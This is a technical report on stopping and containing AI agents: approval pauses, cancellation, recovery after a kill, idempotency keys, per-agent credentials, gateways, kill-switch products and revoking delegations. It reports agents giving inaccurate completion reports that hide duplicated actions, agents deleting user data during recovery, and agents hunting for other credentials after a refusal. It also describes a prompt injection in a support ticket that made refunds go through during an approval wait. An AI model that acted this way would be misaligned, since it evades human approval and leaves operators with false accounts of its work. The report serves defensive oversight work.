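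The pause in LangGraph therefore holds back later rounds, and the gap lasts for one round. A developer can use this by making every sensitive action depend on the approval, instead of letting some run in parallel with it.

Resuming a paused run causes a different problem in both versions of LangGraph. As LangGraph's documentation explains, they restart the paused step from its beginning, so anything the step did before requesting approval happens again. If a step pays a refund and then asks permission to close the case, it pays the refund again once permission is granted, unless the payment service recognises the repeat. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's framework keep the completed work and did not repeat it.

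Moving agents to Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that a program can resume after a crash, may not prevent all of these failures. Khan ran the same four tests there, with automatic retries turned off. Temporal did not repeat a completed effect, even when Khan forced it to replay the run's whole history. But a parallel action still took effect during the approval wait, and work still took effect after it had timed out.

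Cancellation in Temporal depended on *heartbeats*, progress signals that a running job sends regularly and that allow it to detect a cancellation. A job that sent heartbeats stopped without producing its effect, but an otherwise identical job without them finished after the caller had seen the cancellation. Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and never implies that a wait in one branch pauses the others, so the engine worked as documented. The company would still have to add heartbeats to its tools and find another way to hold back parallel actions.

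### How often models trigger the approval gap

An action can bypass an approval pause only if something starts it in parallel, and how often that happens depends on the model. Khan gave models ten written tasks and counted how often they requested a sensitive action in the same reply as a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it requested the sensitive action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate also varied by provider, with Llama 3.3 70B almost never combining the requests through one but doing so 8% of the time through another.

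Khan then connected live models to LangGraph, using three tasks that had often produced such requests. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the sensitive action took effect during the approval pause:

| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

None of the 1,200 runs leaked when Khan sent every effect through a gate outside the framework. Without the gate, an effect leaked every time a model combined the requests. That rate is less surprising because Khan had put the approval pause on one branch of the workflow and the sensitive action on another, and earlier tests had already shown that LangGraph runs both. The live test mainly measures how often these models produce the triggering request on tasks chosen to encourage it.

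On more natural tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, an existing benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Across 431 replies containing tool calls, the models tended to look things up in parallel and then act in sequence. In 71 of these replies they requested at least one change that would need approval, and none of the 71 also contained a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 replies of this kind, and Claude never did.

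This caution seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs may be common. In τ-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two changes, although not always independent ones. Paying a refund and emailing the customer are also independent changes, so the payments company should not rely on the model to request them separately.

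An attacker can also provoke the pattern. Khan planted an instruction in a support ticket to issue a refund and ran four models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the run was waiting for approval.

These experiments show that the failures exist in particular versions of the frameworks, but not how often they happen in production. Khan wrote the model-free tests to expose these failures. Later releases may fix some of them, and newer models may combine requests more or less often. The study didn't cover hosted agent platforms, whose internal workings outsiders can't inspect.

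Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 direct examples from other people. Six were about work repeated after a pause, five about parallel approvals and two about cancellation. In one of the cancellation reports, a LlamaIndex job ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. None of the five approval reports describes an action that took effect while someone was still deciding. Khan suggests that operators may never learn that the action came before their rejection, or may blame the tool.

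## Finding out what the stopped agent had already done

Killing an agent can destroy its *working state* (the conversation so far, its plan and its progress) and the company's knowledge of what the agent has done in the outside world. Saving the working state outside the process protects most of it, but the company still can't tell from a saved conversation whether the payment service paid the last few refunds.

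### How saved state makes a kill cheap

A kill destroys whatever the agent kept only in memory, but it does much less damage when the log is outside the process, as in Anthropic's hosted service. Candea and Fox (2003) argue for such designs in *Crash-Only Software*. They reason that every program crashes eventually, so developers should make crashing the only way to stop a program and recovery the only way to start it. All important lasting data goes into separate stores, such as databases, which must survive crashes too. The off switch, such as KILL, is outside the program and uses none of its code, which makes it suitable for stopping a misbehaving agent. Recovery code also runs at every start, so developers are likely to find its faults before an emergency. In an informal comparison, three systems all restarted faster after a crash than after a clean shutdown (Windows XP took 48 seconds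 instead of 61) and lost no important data.

*Durable execution*, the method Temporal uses, applies the same idea to long tasks. After a crash, the engine replays the program but reuses the saved results of completed steps instead of running them again, as Temporal's *Activity Definition* explains. A step can be a tool call, and Temporal recommends saving the results of model calls the same way.

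Saving the model's replies matters because a model can respond differently to the same conversation. An agent that had settled on a refund of $40 might request $45 after a restart, and *ACRFence* (2026) reports that such altered calls get past checks for duplicates. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore proposes logging every model output and tool response. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a working system that returns an agent's conversation and its controlled environment to an earlier *checkpoint*, or saved point. The system takes the earlier replies and tool results from its log instead of calling the model or the tools again. With state saved this way, an operator who kills a two-hour run loses little more than its current step.

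### The gap between acting and recording

Candea and Fox limited their design to services in one data centre under one organisation's control, so it does not cover an outside payment company. For operations that are unsafe to repeat, they suggest rolling them back, compensating for them or tolerating the inconsistency.

The harness has to pay the refund in one system and record the payment in another, and a kill can come between the two steps. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that changing the order does not help. If the harness pays first, the kill can leave a refund with no record, and a replacement may pay it again. If the harness records the payment first, the kill can leave a record of a refund that never happened.

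A durable execution engine can also lack a record of a completed step. Temporal describes a worker that finishes a step and crashes just before reporting it. The engine has no record of the result, so it runs the step again, which could charge a customer twice. Killing a worker can cause the same repetition unless the operator also ends the run in the engine.

Amazon's engine lets developers choose which error to risk. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* describes two settings:

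- *At least once*, the default. The engine sends off a start record, runs the step without waiting for confirmation, and runs it again after an interruption.
- *At most once*. The engine waits until it has saved the start record. After an interruption it reports an error instead of repeating the step.

The at-most-once setting applies to each attempt separately, so the developer must also turn off retries. Pydantic's agent framework, which can use Amazon's engine, keeps the at-least-once default but lets developers change it for a single tool, such as one that charges cards. At most once with no retries is safer for payments by an agent that someone may have to stop, because a payment whose outcome is uncertain then waits for a person to find out what happened.

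### Four refunds with the same log entry

Suppose the operator kills all three copies of the refund agent while four refunds are in flight. The harness wrote each call to its log before sending it, and the network happened to lose one request:

| Refund | Entry in the agent's log | Actual position at the kill |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sent, no result | Paid, with the reply on its way back |
| B | Sent, no result | Lost on the network, never to arrive |
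| C | Sent, no result | Accepted, with the payment still being processed |
| D | Sent, no result | On its way to the payment service |

An investigator cannot tell from the log which of these cases occurred, because the harness can record only what it sends and receives, and it has sent four requests and received nothing.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* describes three ways to act on an unknown outcome, each of which risks a different error. If the company owes the customers these refunds and sends all four again, it pays refunds A, C and D twice. If it assumes all four succeeded, B's customer gets nothing. If the refunds were mistakes and the company reverses all four, it takes money from B's customer for a refund that never arrived.

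Databases built to work together can resolve such doubts by running a recovery protocol, but an independent payment service doesn't run one with its customers' agents.

### Recording the intention first

Under Joshi's rule, the harness logs each call before the tool starts, which produces an *intent log*. Each refund entry would contain the order, original charge, amount, run and time. If the harness also waits for the entry to be safely stored before sending the request, the log will contain every refund the agent could have made.

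Each step must wait for confirmation that its start record has been stored. Under Amazon's default setting, a step can begin before its record reaches storage, and a crash could then lose the record, so a missing record would not prove that nothing happened.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how much such a log achieves. Xu replayed 96 collected model responses through an experimental harness and injected faults such as crashes and lost replies, running 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A separate record at the receiving end showed what had actually happened. The full version of the harness recorded each intended action, labelled each request so that the receiver could recognise repeats, and checked with the receiver after a crash.

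When Xu turned off only that last check, the harness could not determine the outcome in any of 100 trials in which it crashed just after the effect, although no effect happened twice. With the check on, it determined the outcome in all 100.

With all these safeguards, the harness handled about a seventh as many actions as a version without them, but it still managed three a second on the slower machine, and the refund agent needs only one. Failure to store evidence was a harder problem. The harness marked an action complete only if its evidence was stored, so when Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Xu ran every test against a purpose-built target on single machines, so the results are better evidence of what each safeguard does than of how often real services fail.

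### Labelling requests so that repeats are harmless

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt never ran, if repeating the action changes nothing, or if the receiver can recognise the repeat. An *idempotency key* is a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise repeats. The service acts only once on each label. Unlike the payments key, an idempotency key isn't secret and gives no permission.

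Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how a large payment company handles repeated requests. In the first version of its interface, Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key, provided it has begun to carry out that request. If the same key arrives again with the same details, Stripe returns the saved result. If the details differ, such as a new amount, Stripe returns an error. When the saved result is a server error, the first version returns that error again, whereas the second version tries to finish work that failed partway.

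The harness must save the key before the call and reuse it on every attempt. AWS warns that a key generated outside a saved step changes on replay, so the service treats the retry as a new request. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the run and the step, which stay the same across retries.

If the four refunds were correct, idempotency keys would almost solve the operator's problem. The operator could resend all four with their original keys, which would pay B for the first time and leave A, C and D paid once each, even if D's first request arrived later. But if the refunds were mistakes, resending them would pay B's customer money that the company had been lucky not to send. The keys make it safe to finish the work, but after stopping a faulty agent, the operator often wants it left unfinished.

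Idempotency keys also expire. The first version of Stripe's API can delete them once they are at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeat as a new request. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. If an operator killed an agent at 10:00 and resent its calls at 10:45, Chargebee would process them as new requests.

### Asking the service what happened

The operator has to read the service's own records to learn the outcome without risking another payment. Stripe's *List all refunds* describes a request that returns each refund with its original charge, amount and time of creation. The operator can compare these with the intent log. Each refund also has a status of pending, requiring action, succeeded, failed or cancelled, according to Stripe's *The Refund object*.

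For the four refunds, the list might show A as succeeded and C as pending, with B and D missing. B will never appear, but D may appear a moment later, and an operator who checks only once would miss it. Matching can also be difficult. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* notes that a business can issue more than one refund against a charge, so two entries for one order could be a duplicate or two legitimate partial refunds.

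*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of a late request. Every check gives the same answer whether the network has lost the request for good or only delayed it, until the delayed request arrives. A procedure that always completes the task when the request is lost must resend it at some point. It will therefore also resend a delayed request, and if the original arrives after that, the action happens twice.

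A known limit on delay would resolve the uncertainty. If a request can take effect no later than Δ seconds after the timeout, and new entries take up to λ seconds to appear in the service's records, a check made Δ + λ seconds after the timeout is reliable. With a limit of 90 seconds and a lag of 30, the operator would need to wait two minutes. Li observes that few services publish such a limit. A rule at the payment service that rejects late requests from the stopped agent would also work, because D could no longer succeed.

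### Reversing what went wrong

Once the operator knows which wrong refunds went through, the company can try a *compensating action*, a new action meant to offset an earlier one, though it seldom fully undoes it. Stripe's *Class Refund* allows a refund to be cancelled only if its status is "requires action", so neither A nor C qualifies. The company would have to charge the customers again or ask for the money back.

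A compensating action, such as reversing a refund, needs the same care as the original because it can also time out or happen twice. It should depend on the confirmed outcome of the refund. Ideally, the service would check that outcome itself and reverse only a refund that exists. Even a successful reversal can leave consequences that the original service can't undo. For example, a customer may have already spent the money, or a supplier may have acted on an offer that the agent later withdrew.

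Few agent systems offer much help in finding out what a stopped agent had already done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any rollback mechanism.

Operators may also struggle to learn which remedies a tool supports. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public Model Context Protocol servers. The standard labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but they have no field for an idempotency key, a way to query an outcome or a compensating action. About a quarter of the tools had no labels at all. Tools may support these things without labelling them, so a company should check what each of its tools supports and record it before an incident.

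### Can an agent sort it out by itself?

A company might restart the agent or start a new one and let it deal with the open calls. Three studies from 2026 tested how well agents recover when a call or a piece of code fails partway. The agents in those studies were still running and could remember what they had tried, whereas a replacement started after a kill has only what the harness saved.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested software that checks whether an action succeeded before allowing a retry. A small Gemini model performed two simulated tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice, in 300 runs with three levels of faults. At the highest level, the software cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the first task and from 76% to 20% on the second.

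The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the ordinary agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. A separate test on the customer task is more useful to an operator. An agent that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, against 28% for one that checked and then retried if necessary. The agent that never retried also completed the task slightly more often. After a stop, an operator usually wants to check without retrying.

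Li's study is much larger and shows where checking stops working. It covered 25,930 episodes with nine models, three production harnesses and a minimal one. The agents handled routine jobs, such as billing several customers or announcing a software release, through six simulated services. Li injected faults at the services and compared a hidden ledger of every effect with what the task required. For the six strongest models, the results depended heavily on the fault:

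| Fault | What the agent could observe | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | A timeout, after which a check could usually find the effect | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | A timeout, after which an early check found nothing | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | An ordinary success | 74% |

The models usually checked before retrying, which worked well when the reply was lost but failed when the request was late. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request still caused a duplicate, mostly because they were waiting for the service's records to update, not for the request itself to arrive. Agents that never resent the request almost always avoided a duplicate.

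Li then tested software that held back each retry for a set time. When every late request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the correct result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84%, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. With idempotency keys, which the software attached automatically, the success rate was 94% and the average episode took a minute and a half.

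Keys made the largest difference. In the original set-up, only two kinds of action accepted one. When Li let every action that was unsafe to repeat accept a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the four models tested, with no other change. The agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without special software. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 late requests that agents resent with the original key caused a duplicate.

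An extra safety layer sometimes led to more duplicates. When the software announced that it would check before any retry, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked a human for help less often, and its rate of duplicates after late requests rose from 50% to 71%. Agents caused fewer duplicates with actions whose results they couldn't check than with those they could, because they usually referred the uncheckable ones to a person. A check that can miss a late request may therefore be more dangerous than no check if it leads the agent to conclude that nothing happened.

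The agents' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had duplicated an action. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. An operator who reads only the refund agent's final message would probably miss a duplicate. Li simulated the services and chose the range of delays, so the percentages are not estimates for real companies. Duplicates may be more common under ordinary instructions, because Li's tasks told agents to perform each action exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve.

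### Harm that duplicate checks miss

Both of those studies injected faults and looked mainly for repeated actions. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied failures that arose naturally in recorded runs of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Agents in AppWorld write short programs that each make several changes. If a program fails on its third change, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the program and runs it again.

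Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 such failures, replayed them, and compared the apps' databases before the failed program, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed that part of the program had taken effect in 145 cases and could judge the agent's recovery in 143. The agent did further harm in 30 of these. After weighting the sample to match all the recorded failures, they estimated the rate at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). The agent repeated an earlier action in 20 of the 30 cases, deleted the user's data in four, and made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, in six.

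Idempotency keys would not stop the agent from placing a wrong order the first time. They also failed to help in a trial of 17 episodes with one local model, because the model gave the same action a new key when it rewrote the program. Li's stronger models reused their keys far more reliably, but the harness can remove this risk by assigning the keys itself.

The harness then needs a rule for deciding when two calls are the same action. Trofimov and Novikov examined a rule that compares the calls' contents. It would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries, depending on how strictly it compared the details. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it. At the payments company, such a rule could mistake a legitimate second $10 refund on an order for a repeat of the first.

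Nearly all the confirmed failures involved a shopping app, one small model accounted for more than half of them, and few of the sampled runs used models from 2026, so the rate for current agents could be quite different. The kinds of harm are still a reason for caution, especially because agents rarely repaired the damage. Across the whole sample, 49 of 51 harmful recoveries left it in place at the end of the run.

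The payments company should therefore settle the four open refunds before any agent resumes the work. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests giving a new agent the record of what its predecessor changed, instead of replaying the failed agent from the start. Trofimov and Novikov would also limit what a recovering agent can change. The refund agent's replacement, for example, could be allowed to read all refunds but issue only those a person has confirmed are still due.

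## Giving each agent access that can be withdrawn separately

To limit the replacement refund agent to reading refunds, the company needs a way to distinguish it from the eleven other agents that use the same payments key. It also needs a way to tell agents apart if it wants to stop one without stopping the others. It can either give each agent its own key to the payment service or put the shared key behind a gateway that gives each agent separate access.

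### A forwarder that can be switched off

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *capability security*, an approach to computer security that began in the 1960s, a program can use an object only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies the object and gives permission to use it. Critics objected that an owner could not take back a capability after handing it out. David Redell had already described a solution in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, used it to answer the critics.

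Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a file for a while. She creates a *forwarder*, a small program that passes requests on to the file, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder instead of one for the file. She keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. Once she uses it, Bob can no longer reach the file, but anyone she gave a different forwarder still can.

This works only if Bob never holds the original capability and nobody else depends on his forwarder. The payments company does not currently meet the first condition, because each of its twelve agents holds the payments key itself.

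Even when the owner sets it up correctly, a forwarder cannot recall a request it has already passed on. It also does not control new access that comes back through it. For example, if an agent asks for a report and receives a download link that works for anyone, the agent can still use the link after the operator turns the forwarder off.

### A separate identity for each agent

The direct modern approach is to give each agent an *identity* (its own record in the systems it uses) and a credential that belongs only to that identity. If the payment service lets the company create twelve keys, the operator can disable the refund agent's key and leave the others working. The service's records will also show which agent's key each request used.

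An agent's identity should also be separate from that of the person it works for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, recommends that agents act under *delegated authority* instead of impersonating users. A request would then identify both the agent and the person it acts for, so an operator could withdraw the agent's permission without locking the person out.

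Microsoft introduced identities of this kind in 2025 in Entra, its service for managing logins. Each *agent identity* comes from a *blueprint*, a record that describes one kind of agent. An administrator can disable a single agent identity, or disable the blueprint to block sign-ins by every agent identity created from it.

Entra's agent identities have no keys of their own. The blueprint holds the credentials, and software uses them to get a token for a particular agent. This leaves fewer secrets to manage, but any program with the blueprint's credential can get tokens for all of the blueprint's agents. If the refund agent's process held that credential, it could continue under another agent's identity after the operator disabled its own. A component outside the agent should therefore hold the credential and request the tokens.

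*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a stricter separation, with a different key for each combination of agent and service. A separate program keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs requests for the agent, so the agent never has a key to copy or leak. A person also signs a *mandate* that limits each key to certain actions and gives it an expiry date. The service can revoke one agent's key without affecting the person's account or other agents. Ganesan has not yet built a full version, so the design has not been tested in practice.

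### Tracing a refund through a credential gateway

A *credential gateway* is a forwarder for services. It holds the real key and makes calls for the agents, each of which has its own access to the gateway. At the payments company, a refund would take this path:

1. The refund agent's tool sends the request to the gateway with a credential that works only there.
2. The gateway identifies the refund agent from the credential and checks that the agent is enabled and may issue refunds.
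3. The gateway logs the request, attaches the payments key and sends it to the payment service.
4. The payment service checks the key and accepts the refund.
5. The gateway logs the reply and returns it to the agent.

Suppose the operator disables the refund agent at the gateway. The agent's next request fails at step 2 and never reaches the payment service. All three copies use the same identity, so the gateway rejects requests from all of them and from any replacement that the supervisor starts. The other eleven agents continue as before, and nobody has to change the payments key.

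The roughly four refunds in flight still go ahead, because the gateway has already forwarded them. A separate key at the payment service could stop one more refund if disabling the key took effect at once, because the service could still reject the one it had not yet accepted.

A gateway gives more control than a secret store, because a secret store gives the agent the key itself. Okta says its product for agents keeps secrets in a vault and issues them on demand, but an agent that has received a secret can keep a copy. Storing a service account's credential in a vault, an option an Okta representative described to SC Media, doesn't make the account any less shared.

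Keeping credentials away from the model has a similar limit. The password manager company 1Password takes this approach and adds checks for each task, according to Anthony's *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification* (2026). A model can't reveal a key it has never received, but to stop only one agent, the operator also needs to know whether the harness has a copy of the key.

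### Choosing how much to cut off

Once agents have separate access, the operator can choose how much of it to withdraw:

| Level | What the gateway refuses | When it fits | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | One call, such as a refund of an unusual amount | One action looks wrong | The agent's next attempt at the same thing |
| Run | Every call from one run | One customer's message contained planted instructions | Other runs of the agent |
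| Agent | Every call from all the agent's copies and runs | The agent's code or model is at fault | Other agents, including any that it has given work |
| Group | Every call from a chosen set of agents | Several agents share faulty code, instructions or memory | Agents outside the set |

To stop one run, the gateway has to identify which run sent each request. The simplest way is to issue a separate credential for each run and let it expire when the run should have ended. The component that issues these credentials must be outside the agent and have a record of the stop. Otherwise, a stopped run could request a new credential and continue.

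The operator can also remove only part of an agent's access. The refund agent could lose permission to issue refunds but still look up orders and answer customers. According to SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026), Orchid Security, another identity company, offers responses that range from changing an agent's permissions to revoking its credentials, suspending its workflows or ending its authority to operate.

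### Suspending access or revoking it for good

Suspension blocks an agent's access but keeps its identity and permissions, so the operator can restore access. Permanent revocation invalidates the agent's credential, and the agent needs a new one before it can work again.

Suspension suits the early stage, when the operator suspects that the refunds are wrong but doesn't yet know. Let *p* be the probability that they are wrong. If a wrong refund costs the company *W* and delaying a correct one costs *D*, allowing a refund has an expected cost of *pW*, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Suspending the agent is cheaper when *p* is greater than *D*/(*D* + *W*). If *W* is 20 times *D*, this threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A permanent revocation takes more work to reverse, which makes *D* larger and raises the threshold.

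If someone may have copied the credential, the operator should revoke it permanently. Suspending it would block both the agent and the thief, but restoring it would let both back in.

Restoring a credential can cause problems even when nothing is wrong with it. The harness may have kept retrying the refused calls and may send them all when access returns. By then, goods may have sold out, or a colleague may have paid some of the refunds by hand. The operator should clear the waiting calls and resolve any uncertain ones before restoring access.

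### What vendors claim for their kill switches

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for agents, but the products differ considerably in which parts of an agent they control. Most of the information below comes from the vendors.

CrowdStrike, a security company, released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. Its press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), describes terminating an agent where it runs, preventing it from restarting and cutting off its network access. Much of this was not yet available at launch. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the working control blocked an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the machine soon but gave no date, and it was also developing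 controls for cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the release as a foundation for coordinated containment.

As with any stop that acts only on the model, the loop can still carry out tool calls from earlier replies. Slashdot quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who calls such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Kaushik says its effectiveness depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which systems the switch covers, and whether an attacker has also compromised the security tools.

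MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, claims finer control. Its Agent Kill Switch can stop a single request, a session, one instance of an agent or a whole *tenant*, meaning everything that belongs to one customer. MuleSoft claims once an operator quarantines an agent, none of MuleSoft's gateways to AI models will carry the agent's traffic and no neighbouring agent will accept its requests. The product also records who intervened and when, at what level, and what the stop affected. These controls may not stop a payment request that bypasses MuleSoft's software.

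MuleSoft also claims that a single Restore command returns the agent to its exact state before the stop, without anyone having to repair its data manually. That helps after a false alarm, but after a prompt injection it could bring back the planted instructions. MuleSoft sensibly advises customers to practise stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in real use.

Okta's claims are harder to reconcile. When Okta (2026) announced its product for agents in March, it promised that its Universal Logout feature could instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens across the enterprise. An undated Okta help page describes a manual procedure, in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the *authorisation server*, which issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes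 them separately.

The third step could affect healthy agents. If several agents get their tokens from the same authorisation server, disabling it prevents all of them from getting new ones. A customer should check which agents share a server before relying on this procedure to stop just one.

According to the help page, unusual behaviour does not trigger the switch automatically. Customers who want a fast response therefore need their own alerts and a written procedure. Okta has since added a gateway that monitors agents' actions as they happen and decides whether to authorise them (Anthony, 2026, *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*). The gateway could block an agent that still holds a valid token, if the agent's calls pass through it.

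### When one agent has given work to another

An agent that gives work to a sub-agent may also *delegate* some of its authority, so stopping the agent must also revoke the authority it delegated. South warns that delegation chains often lack clear rules for narrowing authority at each step. In Ganesan's design, a sub-agent's mandate must be a subset of its parent's, so it can't permit any service or action that the parent's doesn't, or last longer.

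Stopping everything below the refund agent can go too far, because delegations can merge as well as branch, as Surapani and colleagues note. Suppose the company authorises a refund agent and a billing agent. Both delegate to a records agent, which in turn delegates to an email agent:

```
company → refund agent  ─┐
                         ├→ records agent → email agent
company → billing agent ─┘
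```

If the operator stops the refund agent, the records agent should keep working for the billing agent. To allow this, *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes letting the operator revoke individual delegations instead of whole agents. It treats each delegation as an *edge*, an arrow from one agent to another. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken path of edges leads to it from a *root*, a trusted starting point such as the company.

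In their notation, *G* is the whole graph and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a path from a root can reach. Revoking an edge *e* should remove the authority of exactly these agents:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without". The formula therefore gives the agents that a root could reach before the revocation but not after it. Liu and colleagues compare this rule with a *tree cascade*, which removes the agent at the end of the revoked edge and everything below it. In the example, the results are:

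| Delegation revoked | Agents that lose authority under VERA | Agents that lose authority in a tree cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Company → refund agent | Refund agent | Refund, records and email agents |
| Refund agent → records agent | None | Records and email agents |
| Refund agent → records agent and billing agent → records agent | Records and email agents | Records and email agents |

The last row shows why the operator has to consider simultaneous revocations together. Revoking either edge alone removes nobody's authority, because the other edge still provides a path. A program that calculated the two results separately and combined them would leave the records agent active, although no path to it remained. When Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on nearly 40,000 sets of edges in randomly generated graphs, it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

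They also tested the rule on LangGraph workflows, running each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times. An agent had more than one parent in 13 of the combinations. In 320 revocations where a shared agent had another valid parent, VERA preserved the agent every time and the tree cascade removed it every time. The repeated runs were deterministic, so the 320 cases contain far fewer distinct situations. VERA's perfect score also follows largely from the rule's definition, so it confirms that the software applies the rule correctly but doesn't show that every company would want it.

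Sharing may be common in real software. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had an agent or step with several parents. Most of the graphs contained loops, which the rule cannot handle directly, so the researchers tested revocation on only 18, where a tree cascade gave the wrong result for 55% of the edges. The graphs show how developers arrange the steps of a program, but they don't measure how often operators revoke a delegation.

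Delegations between organisations cause the opposite error. If the email agent depended entirely on the refund agent but belonged to another company, a stop that covered only the payments company's systems would miss it. In the LangGraph tests, a cascade confined to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organisation.

In VERA, the delegating organisation signs each delegation, and the receiving organisation signs a list of those it has accepted. Another organisation can then check who has lost authority without querying a central service. Checking a graph of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and the check is needed only when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call. VERA does not deliver the revocation to the other organisation, and it cannot protect against an organisation that signs contradictory records.

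The rule determines which agents keep their authority, but not what happens to work they have already received. The records agent may still have 40 refunds from the refund agent in its queue. It should keep running for billing, but without processing those refunds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule. Each task should therefore carry a record of the delegation it came from, so that the records agent, or a gateway in front of it, can reject tasks that came through a revoked delegation.

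The operator also has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If the refund agent allowed the records agent to change refunds and the billing agent allowed it only to read them, then stopping the refund agent should leave the records agent able to read refunds but not change them.

### More identities to manage

Separate access creates administrative work. If twelve agents each need their own key to six services, the company has 72 keys to create, replace and remove. A gateway reduces this to 18 credentials, one for each agent and one for each service. Giving each run its own credential would multiply the number again, so it is practical only if software issues the credentials and they expire automatically.

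Companies struggle to keep track of their agents. In the survey that Zorz describes, most leaders were confident that they could list every agent at their company, but six in ten of those leaders had found an unapproved or unknown one in the past year. NewCore's chief executive proposes the rule "no owner, no credential". This would prevent new agents from getting official access before someone takes responsibility for them, but it wouldn't stop an employee from giving an agent a personal login.

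South warns that vendors' proprietary identity systems would force developers to build a separate connection for each system and consider different security weaknesses in each.

### Services that offer only one key

Many tools still rely on fixed keys. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, which found that 53% used fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited tokens. Some services that use fixed keys let a customer create several, so each agent can have its own. If a service allows only one, the company needs a gateway.

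In Ganesan's design, a broker similarly obtains the older kind of token without showing it to the model. The design marks actions that use this token as less protected, because the service still accepts a secret that works for anyone who holds it.

Even with a gateway, the payment service treats all twelve agents as one customer, so the shared key still causes problems with the service's rate limits and records. The gateway can compensate by setting a limit for each agent and attaching its own reference to every request, if the payment service has a field for one. But if the payment service disables the key, all twelve agents stop.

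### A gateway that fails or leaks

The gateway is a new point of failure. If it stops working, none of the agents can use the payment service. A standby gateway reduces that risk, but it needs an up-to-date list of disabled agents. Otherwise the refund agent could regain access when the main gateway fails.

A gateway also puts valuable keys in one place, as Drift did with its customers' tokens. An intruder who takes over the gateway can act as any agent at any connected service. The company should run the gateway separately from the agents, limit who can change its settings and give each upstream key no more permission than the agents need. It should also be ready to replace those keys quickly, which is easier than replacing a shared key in twelve places because only the gateway needs the new ones.

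### Agents that can reach other credentials

Disabling an agent's official access has little effect if the agent can find another credential. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, using AI tools already installed there to search for them. An agent that can read its owner's files may find the same keys, whether planted instructions direct it to search or it searches on its own after a request is refused.

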